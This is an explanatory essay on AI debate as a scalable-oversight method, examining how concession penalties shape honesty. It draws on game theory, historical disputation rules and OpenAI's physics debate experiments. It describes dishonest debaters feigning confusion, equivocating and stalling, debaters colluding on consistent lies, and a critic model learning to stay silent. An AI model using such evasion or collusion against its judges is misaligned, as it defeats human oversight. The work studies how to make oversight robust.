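# Debate as scalable oversight: whether honesty is rewarded when concessions count as points

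## What AI debate is and what a concession can cost

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue before a judge. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, decides who won. Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training, and users can treat it as advice about what to believe. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018, and most later work starts from their rules.

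Debate is meant to reward honesty, but whether it does depends heavily on how much a concession lowers a debater's score. A concession is an explicit admission that the opponent's claim or objection is right. A debater who discovers halfway through that the other side is right can concede or keep arguing, and the scoring rules determine which choice earns the higher score.

### The oversight problem

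Developers often train AI systems by rewarding the outputs that people approve of, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine a layperson who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has an incentive to be lazy and give answers that sound plausible. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive. Cruder versions of the problem have already occurred. One agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip the human evaluator watched.

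Reading more carefully helps little. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Someone would have to check every passage, and no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report only the most surprising one, and the finished paper might not show that it had done so.

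Scalable oversight is a general term for methods that let a weaker supervisor check or train a more capable AI system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the need in training as getting a reliable reward signal when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises.

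An alternative to debate is consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent would have a motive to bring up.

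### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two agents, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and give their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

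Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. This makes the game constant-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Most of the literature uses the zero-sum special case, where a win might be worth +1 and a loss −1.

The agents learn by self-play, much as AlphaZero learned Go. They debate each other many times, possibly as two copies of one network, and training strengthens whatever tends to win. Human judges don't have to watch every debate, since developers can train another model to predict their verdicts. After training, the system can answer the question without a debate.

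Their running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer and better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it sees nothing further that could change the judge's mind.

Suppose that Alice, instead of bringing up the passport, had dropped Alaska and switched to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues want her to lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They grant that this would be an odd rule for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they care about the end of training, when both agents already open with their best arguments. So in the original game, a debater who changes its mind loses the whole debate.

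The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. If the claim is true, they hope, both agents will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and neither has to lie, because Bob can give the same answer as Alice.

A toy model in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows how much depends on that claim. Agents who know the right answer debate a question with two possible answers before a judge who takes evidence at face value and ignores the fact that the agents selected it. The agents commit to their answers one after the other. If they agree, the judge accepts the shared answer and each agent has an even chance of getting the credit. With two agents and a long enough debate, both answer truthfully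 if evidence for the truth is slightly more persuasive than evidence for the falsehood. If it is slightly less persuasive, both answer falsely, even when they would mildly prefer the judge to be right. The first agent answers falsely because it knows a true answer would lose the debate, and the second agrees because it prefers an even chance of credit to defending the true answer and losing.

The 2018 paper's only experiment with AI debaters was small and is now mainly of historical interest. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% if the liar could change the story during the game.

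### How one checkable step can settle a very large question

The theoretical case for debate is that a judge can settle a question without going through all the reasoning behind the answer. Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). The judge can check whether one number is prime, but not a trillion of them.

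Alice states the total for the whole range and the total for the lower half, and subtraction gives the upper half. The halves have to add up, so if her total for the whole range is false, at least one of the halves must be false. Bob says which half is wrong. Alice splits that half in two and gives the new counts, and Bob again picks the false one. After forty halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply at any stage.

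The full justification for Alice's answer is a tree with about a trillion leaves, and the judge has looked at only one. That is enough because Bob chose the path to that leaf, and he gains from finding a false branch. If he cannot lead the debate to an error, the tree probably doesn't contain one.

This generalises. Write H for the judge's verdict on question q after reading the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Alice can win if

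∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

or in words: there is an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement such that, whatever Bob replies to that, and so on until the judge says yes. Computer scientists have long known that formulas of this shape capture a class of problems called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" here means polynomial: the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.) Hence the theorem of Irving and colleagues: for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judging procedure under which optimal play in debate gives the right answer. A judge who can only check a solution offered by a single AI gets as far as NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify, which most computer scientists believe to be a much smaller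 class.

Later work has shown that the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) models a computation as a circuit of simple logical gates, and Alice writes out every step. Bob either accepts all of it or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up three values and checks them. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads about log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

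These striking results depend on strong assumptions, including that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Alice must know the exact count for any interval Bob picks. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the honest side in the original scheme may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Debaters with limited computing power also face obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

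The theorem also assumes a judge without systematic errors. The judge may be slow and ignorant, but must get the last small step right. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on how to score debates, states this assumption explicitly and expresses doubt that real people meet it. That doubt seems fair, because random mistakes at the last step average out over many debates, while debaters can exploit predictable ones. Even the digit experiment showed a slight sign of this. The classifier's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9.

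The existence of a winning strategy also does not mean that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises this objection against the whole complexity-theoretic approach. Amodei and Irving acknowledged the problem when they proposed debate, writing in OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate* (2018) that self-play had worked well for games such as Go but came with no theoretical guarantees.

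### Equilibrium, dominance and commitment

Calling honesty "the best strategy" in a game can mean several things, and the differences matter for training. In one example debate, a proposer offers a two-part answer and a critic looks for flaws in it. The proposer can be honest, or can tell a lie with its flaw in part 1 or in part 2. The table gives the proposer's score. The game is zero-sum, so the critic's score is the negative of the proposer's.

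| Proposer | Critic checks part 1 | Critic checks part 2 | Critic checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lie, flaw in part 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Lie, flaw in part 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, the proposer is honest in every equilibrium, because if a lie is succeeding, the critic gains by checking somewhere else, and if it is failing, the proposer gains by telling the truth. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also use equilibrium to test debate formats. They say a format promotes truth on a question if equilibrium play produces only true answers. They also show that a debate's length can matter. In their simplified model, each argument reveals one fact about the world, and either debater can show the judge every fact the answer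 depends on if there are at least as many rounds as facts. With fewer rounds, a debater is not guaranteed to be able to do this.

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. In the table, honesty is dominant for the proposer and checking both parts is dominant for the critic, so the critic doesn't need to guess what kind of lie the proposer might tell.

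If checking both parts takes too much effort, the option in the last column is unavailable. The critic then has no dominant strategy, because the right place to look depends on the lie. The game still has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Every lie loses to at least one response, so a proposer who must commit first does best to be honest. But if the critic habitually checks only part 1, a lie with its flaw in part 2 scores as well as the truth, and the proposer has no incentive to return to honesty until the critic learns to look elsewhere. Li and colleagues consider the Stackelberg guarantee much weaker than the dominant-strategy one, and think training for dominant strategies is far more stable in practice.

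### Four treatments of a concession

Real debaters can also stop and admit that the other side is right, an option the table leaves out. Debate formats differ greatly in how heavily they penalize this.

Conceding loses the game. A debater may see that the opponent is right but still have some chance p of persuading the judge. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, conceding yields −1 for certain, while continuing yields 2p − 1 on average, which is better for any p above zero. With a 5% chance of fooling the judge, continuing yields −0.9 on average. So a format can reward the honest side for winning and still give the losing side no reason to admit defeat. Irving and colleagues compared a similar problem to Go, where a player who is behind will start a large, risky fight because only the result counts. A losing debater might likewise turn to misleading claims. They suggested that graded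 scores, instead of just a win or loss, might discourage such gambles.

A judge who reliably gets the last step right does not need a confession, so this matters more when the judge is fallible and a confession could have helped.

The arithmetic also depends on the debater's own estimate of p, which AI debaters have tended to set too high. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten language models and privately asked each model after every speech how likely it was to win. Average confidence rose from 73% to 83% over three rounds. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by rating their own chances at 75% or more, which cannot be right for both. The models date from early 2025 and argued policy motions that have no answer key, so the figures may not carry over to current systems or factual questions. Still, a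 debater that overrates its chances will keep fighting in some cases where even a concession with a small penalty would have been the better choice.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tested formal rules under which a speaker who concedes the opponent's original claim, or retracts their own, ends the debate and loses it. They ran 192 debates among thirteen students and nine set-ups of AI models, and separately asked crowdworkers which speakers seemed more persuasive. The crowdworkers ranked all nine AI set-ups above every student, but under the formal rules the AI models did substantially worse and the students were competitive. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, so the ranking is probably out of date. The results still illustrate that a debate can have a different winner when it is scored by rules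 about concessions and retractions rather than by a judge's general impression.

In competitive debating among people, conceding an argument does not usually lose the contest. Vancouver Debate's glossary entry *Concede (or "Concession")* explains that in one common format the other team gets the conceded argument but must still show why it matters. A debater can therefore give up a weak point to protect a strong one, which makes it easier to be honest about small things. Conceding the claim that decides the contest still means losing. In the 2018 game, refuting a single one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win. This rule keeps the debate on one branch of the tree, but it also means that any admission could lose the game.

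*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring rule under which conceding carries no penalty. Each statement is scored as it is made, with +1 for an apparently decisive refutation, −2 for suffering one, and 0 for conceding, so the debaters' scores no longer sum to zero. A debater who expects its next lie to be exposed does better to concede and keep the score it has built up.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposes rewarding one limited kind of concession. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without that argument, "nobody can know" would win every debate. They were much warier of rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check against, so the two could collude on a pair of lies that fit together. Any scheme that rewards admissions has this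 problem, because the more the debaters gain by agreeing, the less reason they have to look for each other's mistakes.

Some experiments don't allow debaters to concede. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid AI debaters to concede or abandon the statement they have to defend, so their persistence is not evidence of what they would do if they were allowed to concede.

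### When silence counts as conceding

A debater might try to avoid an admission by not replying, but many formats treat silence as a concession. Vancouver Debate defines conceding as a failure to respond, and the *General Debate Judge Guide* instructs judges at student tournaments to treat an unanswered argument as valid even if they disagree with it. In the formal argument game of *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013), a player who passes declares defeat.

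The same idea appears in a game that the OpenAI researchers played among themselves. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal only one pixel per debate. If Alice falsely claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win immediately by revealing it. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right about the pixel.

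The rule works well there because a reply takes little effort and settles the point. It is easier to evade in ordinary language, where a debater can avoid conceding by saying anything at all. In the physics experiments of Barnes and colleagues, dishonest debaters sometimes pretended not to understand the question. The rule also penalizes honest debaters who run out of time. Competitive debaters lose credit for each point they leave unanswered, but Irving and colleagues deliberately dropped that requirement because a debater who must answer everything cannot concentrate on the one decisive flaw.

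Yet in the scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues described in 2023, no human judges the debate once the system is trained and in use. The user trusts the first model's answer unless the second model points out a flaw. The second model may stay silent because it checked everything and found no flaw, because it missed one, or because it has learned that objecting is not rewarded, and the user cannot tell which from its silence.

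## Contests among people in which an admission decides the point

Long before AI, it was hard to tell an honest silence from an evasive one. People have argued for a verdict under explicit rules about admissions since at least the fourth century BC, so they have had a long time to find loopholes in those rules.

### Aristotle's rules for the answerer

Aristotle's *Topics* describes contests in which an answerer defends a thesis against a questioner. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions and tries to derive the opposite of the thesis from the answers. The questioner can use only what the answerer grants, so any yes may be the admission that defeats the thesis.

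An answerer who cared only about saving the thesis would grant as little as possible. In much of Book VIII, Aristotle tries to make that a bad strategy. In chapter 4, he separates the mistake of taking up a wrong position from the mistake of defending it badly, so an answerer can lose the thesis and still have answered well. In chapter 5, he says, roughly, that the answerer should accept a premise that people find more plausible than the questioner's intended conclusion, and may refuse one that they find less plausible. In chapter 6, he advises an answerer who is about to make a fatal admission to say that it is fatal while making it. Nobody will then blame the answerer personally for the result, since he granted the point "with his eyes open".

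In Chapter 7, Aristotle always allows an answerer who cannot follow a question to say "I do not understand". The answerer also need not say yes or no to a question that could mean two things. If he notices an ambiguity, he should point it out at once and explain in which sense the claim is true and in which it is false. If he waits, nobody can be sure that he saw it the first time. But when the question is clear and simple, he must answer yes or no.

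Somebody still has to decide whether the question was clear. For general claims, Aristotle sets out a more mechanical test in chapter 2. The questioner lists several cases in which the claim holds and may then demand an objection. If the answerer has none, the questioner may claim the admission. This test is attractive because an audience can assess a counterexample much more easily than it can tell whether someone is really confused. In chapter 8, Aristotle says that an answerer who refuses a well-supported general claim without a counterexample or counterargument shows "ill-temper". He adds that even a counterargument may not justify a refusal. Zeno's arguments against motion were hard to answer, but people were still right to say that things move.

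The scheme's weakness is enforcement. In chapter 11, Aristotle calls anyone who obstructs a discussion a bad partner in a common task, including an answerer who fails to grant the obvious or to understand the point of a question. But a bad partner loses only his reputation, and if he won't answer, the questioner can rebuke him or break off the discussion. Against an opponent who will try anything to avoid seeming beaten, Aristotle thinks it fair to try anything in return, though "not good form". He finally recommends not arguing with casual acquaintances.

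Answerers' reluctance to admit things also changes how questioners argue. Answerers refuse premises that are too close to the thesis because they can see what will follow, so in chapter 1 Aristotle teaches questioners to hide what they need. They should ask for a broader claim that implies the needed one, present a crucial premise as a mere illustration, and leave the most important question until late. He even suggests padding the argument with unnecessary material, as people do when they draw false geometrical figures, because the detail hides where the fallacy is. This is an early description of something close to an obfuscated argument. Penalising admissions therefore has a drawback that a judge could easily miss, which is that it gives even a questioner with a good case a reason to make it hard to follow.

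### What a medieval respondent had to concede

Logicians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries turned this kind of contest into a much stricter exercise, the *obligatio*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes several versions. In the most studied version, the opponent posits a statement, which both sides may know to be false, and the respondent agrees to uphold it until the opponent ends the exercise. The opponent then proposes more statements one by one, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each.

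Walter Burley wrote a standard set of rules in about 1302, which Uckelman quotes in translation in *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*. The respondent must concede whatever follows from the posited statement together with his earlier answers, and deny whatever is incompatible with them. Burley calls every other statement irrelevant. The respondent concedes an irrelevant statement if he knows it is true, denies it if he knows it is false, and doubts it otherwise.

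Each statement has a correct reply, which is often to concede, so a respondent loses nothing by conceding when he should, and most of the reason to dodge is gone. He fails by answering wrongly, typically by being led into a contradiction. He also may not avoid conceding a statement by doubting it if it follows from what he has already granted.

The drawback is that a concession is weak evidence of what is true. Suppose the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. He next proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason–Dixon line, the traditional boundary between the northern and southern states. This is irrelevant and true, so the respondent concedes it, and he must then also concede that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. If the opponent proposes the same two statements in the reverse order, the respondent has to deny both. He denies the first because the capital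 of Pennsylvania is really north of the line. It then follows that Atlanta is not south of the line, so perfect play requires him to deny that it is, even though he knows it is.

An opponent can exploit this systematically. Let p be the posited falsehood and q any statement compatible with it, such as "it is snowing in Atlanta". The opponent proposes "not-p or q". If p implies q, this proposal follows from what the respondent is upholding. Otherwise the proposal is irrelevant, and true because p is false. The respondent must concede it in either case. But p and "not-p or q" together imply q, so he must then concede that it is snowing in Atlanta.

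Roger Swyneshed proposed a different rule in the 1330s, under which the respondent considers only what follows from the posited statement and ignores his earlier answers. The order of the questions no longer matters, but he may have to concede three statements that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the general duty to grant what one believes has only a marginal role in these disputations. Historians still disagree about the purpose of the disputations, though consistency was clearly a large part of it. Consistency is a poor substitute for truth if a judge wants to know the facts, because admissions that follow from a player's earlier admissions are only as reliable as the ones he started with.

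### The dropped argument

In American policy debate, two teams of two argue over a proposed policy before a judge. No rule fixes the correct reply to each claim, and judges have often relied instead on the convention that silence counts as conceding. Ben Lerner writes in his novel *The Topeka School*, quoted in the 3NR debate blog's post *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), that a "dropped argument" is conceded "no matter its quality, its content".

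Under this convention, the judge does not have to rule on arguments that nobody contested. The convention also rewards making more arguments than the other team can answer, a tactic that debaters call spreading, from "speed" and "reading". According to America Magazine, speeches often exceeded 300 words a minute, about double the pace of ordinary conversation. Smelko and Smelko (2013), in *Debate 101*, a textbook from the main American debating association, observe that nationally competitive debaters have become "argument making machines" more than persuaders. They attribute this to the time limits and the number of arguments available.

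Their time limits are tight. The negative team's second main speech lasts eight minutes. After a short cross-examination, the same team gives a five-minute rebuttal, and the affirmative side then has five minutes to reply to what may be thirteen minutes of argument. Even with equal time, the defence is at a disadvantage if arguments take longer to refute than to make. If a bad argument takes ten seconds to read out and twenty to refute, a team that only refutes can answer only half of them.

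Spreading carries little risk. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, debaters must answer an argument at the first opportunity and cannot come back to it later, but the team that made the argument may quietly abandon it if it no longer looks useful. So a team can make ten weak arguments, see which one the opponents miss, and spend its remaining speeches on that one. Aristotle also describes a version of this tactic. In chapter 10, he lists four ways of blocking an argument, the worst of which is to raise objections that would take longer to answer than the time left for discussion.

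Judges have some ways to limit the damage. The *General Debate Judge Guide* has the judge weigh how much each surviving argument matters, so one dropped argument need not decide the round. According to Vancouver Debate, judges in the World Schools, British Parliamentary and Canadian National formats do not always follow the convention that an unanswered argument is agreed, and the team that made the argument has to keep stressing its importance in later speeches. This reduces the reward for making many arguments, but the judge has to do the work that the convention was supposed to save. That trade-off is awkward in AI debate because the judge is the weaker party.

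### Refusing to admit a fact in a lawsuit

In US federal civil cases, Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party send the other a written request to admit that a statement is true or that a document is genuine. If the other party doesn't answer or object within thirty days, the matter counts as admitted. Silence is therefore a concession, as it is in policy debate. But the parties have much more time to respond than the five minutes allowed in policy debate, and a court can limit the number of requests if one side tries to overwhelm the other with them.

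A party that replies without admitting the statement must deny it specifically or explain in detail why it can neither admit nor deny it. If only part of the statement is true, the party must admit that part. It can plead ignorance only if it states that it has made a reasonable inquiry and that the information it knows or can readily obtain is not enough for an answer. This is stricter than Aristotle's rule in the *Topics*, which lets an answerer simply say that he doesn't understand. If the court finds an answer inadequate, it can order a better one or treat the matter as admitted.

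Rule 36 also makes an admission less risky. An admission settles the matter for the current case, but nobody can use it against the party in another proceeding. The court may also let the party withdraw it if that would help decide the case on its merits and would not unfairly harm the other side.

Rule 37(c)(2) sets the penalty for refusing to admit something that the other side later proves. The other side can ask for the reasonable expenses of proving it, including lawyers' fees. The court must order the refusing party to pay unless the request was objectionable, the point was of no substantial importance, the party had reasonable grounds to think it could win on the point, or there was some other good reason for the refusal. The third exception matters most for honesty, because it protects people who were wrong but had a fair case.

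### How large a penalty has to be

A simple model shows when a penalty for evasion works. Suppose a debater realises that the opponent is right about some claim. The debater can concede and lose 1 point, or pretend not to understand, as dishonest debaters did in OpenAI's physics debates. If the judge detects the pretence, which happens with probability q, the debater loses the 1 point plus a penalty k. Otherwise the debater loses nothing.

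Pretending therefore costs q(1 + k) on average, and conceding pays only if

q(1 + k) > 1, or equivalently k > 1/q − 1.

If the judge catches 30% of evasions, the extra penalty k must exceed about 2.33 points. With no extra penalty (k = 0), the condition fails for every catch rate q below 1, so a debater has no reason to stop evading if being caught only gives the opponent the point.

The required penalty grows with the number of points lost by conceding. If a debater loses c points for conceding instead of 1, the condition becomes k > c(1/q − 1), so an admission that loses 10 points needs a penalty above 23.3 when q is 0.3. A fixed penalty will therefore deter evasion on minor points but not on the ones that decide the debate.

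Rule 37(c)(2) has the same weakness. Suppose a fact is worth $100,000 to a party and would cost the other side $20,000 to prove, so k, the cost of proof divided by the value of the point, is 0.2. If we ignore the party's own legal costs, it does better by admitting the fact only if q, the chance that the other side proves it, is above 1/1.2, or about 83%. The penalty is weakest when proof costs little relative to the value of the point.

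The model leaves out debaters who really are confused. If the judge mistakes genuine confusion for pretence with probability f, a confused debater loses f(1 + k) on average. At the smallest penalty that deters pretenders, 1 + k equals 1/q, so this loss is f/q. The table assumes that f is 10%.

| Chance of catching a pretender (q) | Penalty needed (k above) | Average loss for a truly confused debater |
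|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 |

In the last row, the judge cannot tell pretence from confusion. A penalty large enough to deter pretenders then makes an honest request for clarification hurt a debater's score as much as a concession would. Raising the penalty can compensate for a judge who catches few pretenders, but not for one who accuses people who are sincerely confused. Developers face a similar trade-off when they penalise AI critics for spurious objections, since some objections that seem spurious are sincere.

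Better questions can reduce the penalty needed to deter feigned confusion. Suppose the questioner rephrases the point twice, so the debater has to feign confusion three times. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the necessary penalty falls from 2.33 to about 0.52. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because a good actor will probably fool the same judge again. Still, this is a reason to follow Aristotle's advice to clear up ambiguities before asking.

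The model also omits the questioner's incentives. In a constant-sum debate, a questioner gains from every penalty on the answerer, and may do best by asking something confusing and then accusing the answerer of pretending. Aristotle's complaint about bad partners also covers questioners who ask contentious questions, and a judge who penalises only answerers would not discourage them.

### When changing one's mind has a cost of its own

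A judge or a rule imposes all these penalties. People may also dislike changing their minds even when nobody is keeping score. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters who want true beliefs but lose something each time they revise one. The model has no judge, and neither debater gains from the other's defeat.

In the smallest version, the debaters disagree over three propositions. Each proposition can be true or false, which gives 2³ = 8 possible positions, and each debater starts at one of these at random. The argument "p, therefore q" eliminates the two positions on which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position is eliminated moves to the remaining one that requires changing the fewest opinions. In the basic model, no argument eliminates the true position.

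Each debater's payoff is

u = w·v − d

where v is the number of true beliefs the debater holds at the end, d is the number of times the debater changed an opinion along the way, and w is the weight on truth. A debater with w = 2.5 will accept up to two and a half changes of mind for one more true belief.

A weight of w = 2.5 per true belief can be too little to make debate worthwhile. A debater who stays at a random starting position has 1.5 true beliefs out of three on average and no revisions, for a payoff of 3.75. One who gets all three right after four changes of mind scores less, at 7.5 − 4 = 3.5. At w = 4.5, the debater who gets all three right scores more, with 9.5 against 6.75 for staying put.

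The debaters choose among sixteen ways of building arguments, which differ in whose beliefs supply the premises and the conclusion. In the boldest approach to one's own views, a debater argues from things she believes to something she rejects, which exposes an inconsistency in her position and forces her to change it. In two "refusenik" strategies, a debater argues from a premise that one side rejects to a conclusion that the other side already accepts, so neither has to change her views and they can talk indefinitely without learning anything. Handfield and colleagues also count a seventeenth option, walking out, as a refusenik strategy.

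When the weight on truth is low, both debaters leave in equilibrium, and on average half their beliefs are true, the same as at the start. This "agreement to disagree" is an equilibrium at all four truth weights that Handfield and colleagues list in their main comparison, from 2.5 to 9.5, because once one debater leaves, the other's choice makes no difference. Where there were several equilibria, they studied the one most favourable to truth, so their results are on the optimistic side.

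At intermediate weights, one debater often free-rides. She leaves most of the elimination of false positions to a bold partner and picks arguments that are less likely to disturb her own beliefs. They would reach the truth faster if both were bold, but each prefers that the other be the bold one. In the same comparison, this problem disappears at the highest weight, 9.5, where both can be bold in equilibrium.

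Accuracy does not rise steadily as w increases. In a borderline region between refusing to debate and debating boldly, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, so the debaters randomise, as in rock, paper, scissors. In equilibrium, each must choose odds that leave the other indifferent between her options. If one debater cares more about truth, the options that lead to truth become more attractive to her, and her opponent must restore the balance by using arguments that frustrate her search more often. Both debaters do this, so they end up with fewer true beliefs even though each wants the truth more.

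Mistakes make debaters even more reluctant. When Handfield and colleagues allow some invalid arguments to succeed, an argument can eliminate the true position, and walking out becomes the best choice over a much wider range of weights. In long debates with errors, less argumentative strategies can also produce more accurate beliefs than relentless ones, because each further argument might eliminate the true position.

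Dividing the payoff by w gives v − d/w, which ranks outcomes in the same way, so caring more about truth is equivalent to facing a smaller penalty for each change of mind. If a designer scored debaters by this formula, the paradox implies that lowering the penalty for concessions would eventually help, but over part of the range it would make the debaters collectively less accurate. The effect is confined to the borderline region and to a model without a judge, so it is a weak reason to keep the penalty high. It is a better reason to check how debaters respond to a small reduction instead of assuming that any reduction is an improvement.

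## OpenAI's physics debates: pretended misunderstanding and the rule to cede or challenge

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researchers Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving studied debates about physics, using human debaters as stand-ins for capable AI systems. They saw debaters avoid making admissions and kept changing the rules to make this harder. The researchers reasoned that if laypeople cannot find rules that get honest answers out of human experts, they will probably struggle to train honesty into AI systems that know more than any expert.

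### Debaters who knew the physics and judges who did not

Each debate had two debaters who understood a physics problem and a judge who didn't. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout. The other had to defend a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the dishonest debater could admit individual points but could not switch to the right answer.

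The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong and that no single argument settles. A question about slinkies worked badly because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why.

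The OpenAI team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. They first planned a more conventional experiment in which debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters and many online workers would judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing or only a single explanation. But the workers rushed, and free-text debates remained unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the question. The team also wanted dishonest debaters to feel that they were at a fundamental disadvantage, so a small statistical edge for honesty would not have been enough.

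### Playing for time

In one free-text debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked the dishonest one whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked the honest debater to explain why two cases with different densities had the same answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater did not want to answer, pretended not to understand the question to gain time, and added a question to take control of the debate.

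Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, so the level doesn't change. Variations in density inside the ice make no difference. A large air bubble is an extreme variation in density, so a debater who answered yes to the question would probably have had trouble arguing that a bubble changes the level.

The debater asked for clarification about whether the overall density changes, which the question did leave open. But the answer is the same either way as long as the ice floats, and a helpful debater could have said so immediately. Aristotle's rule for ambiguous questions would have exposed the stalling, because it requires the answerer to explain in which sense the claim is true and in which it is false. A judge who doesn't know the physics cannot tell that the distinction is irrelevant, and may mistake the stalling for care.

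Dishonest debaters also ignored questions or complained that a question was too vague to answer. But while preparing dishonest arguments, the team discovered that several promising physics problems were underspecified and that a reasonable person could defend a different answer. Punishing every complaint about vagueness would therefore have punished some accurate ones.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described two more evasions. A debater would pretend that a criticism referred to something else, or reply that the real mistake was in the critic's own argument. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and in many debates the two debaters ended up repeating variations on their best points.

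Filan asked whether this was just a problem of reading comprehension, and Barnes thought it was more than that. Someone listening to two physicists argue about an unfamiliar problem, each alleging an error by the other, cannot know which alleged error to look into, however closely they listen, but the physicists do know. The team therefore looked for rules under which the debaters' own choices would reveal where the error was.

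A dishonest debater could also take control of the debate by being the first to offer a breakdown of the problem. The breakdown could lead to the wrong answer even if every claim in it was true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such a case than when they built their own. In the revised format, the debaters therefore write at the same time, and each presents a case and attacks the other's.

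### One iceberg with two meanings

When the team tried forcing debaters to commit to specific claims, dishonest debaters changed what the claims meant. In another debate, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The argument works only if "the iceberg" means two different things.

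| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

While the air is trapped, it fills some of the space below the waterline. When it escapes, the ice sinks and fills more of that space, but the total hardly changes. If the honest debater denied that displacement increases, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant displacement by the ice alone, but if the honest debater denied that the water would spill over, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant displacement by the ice and air together.

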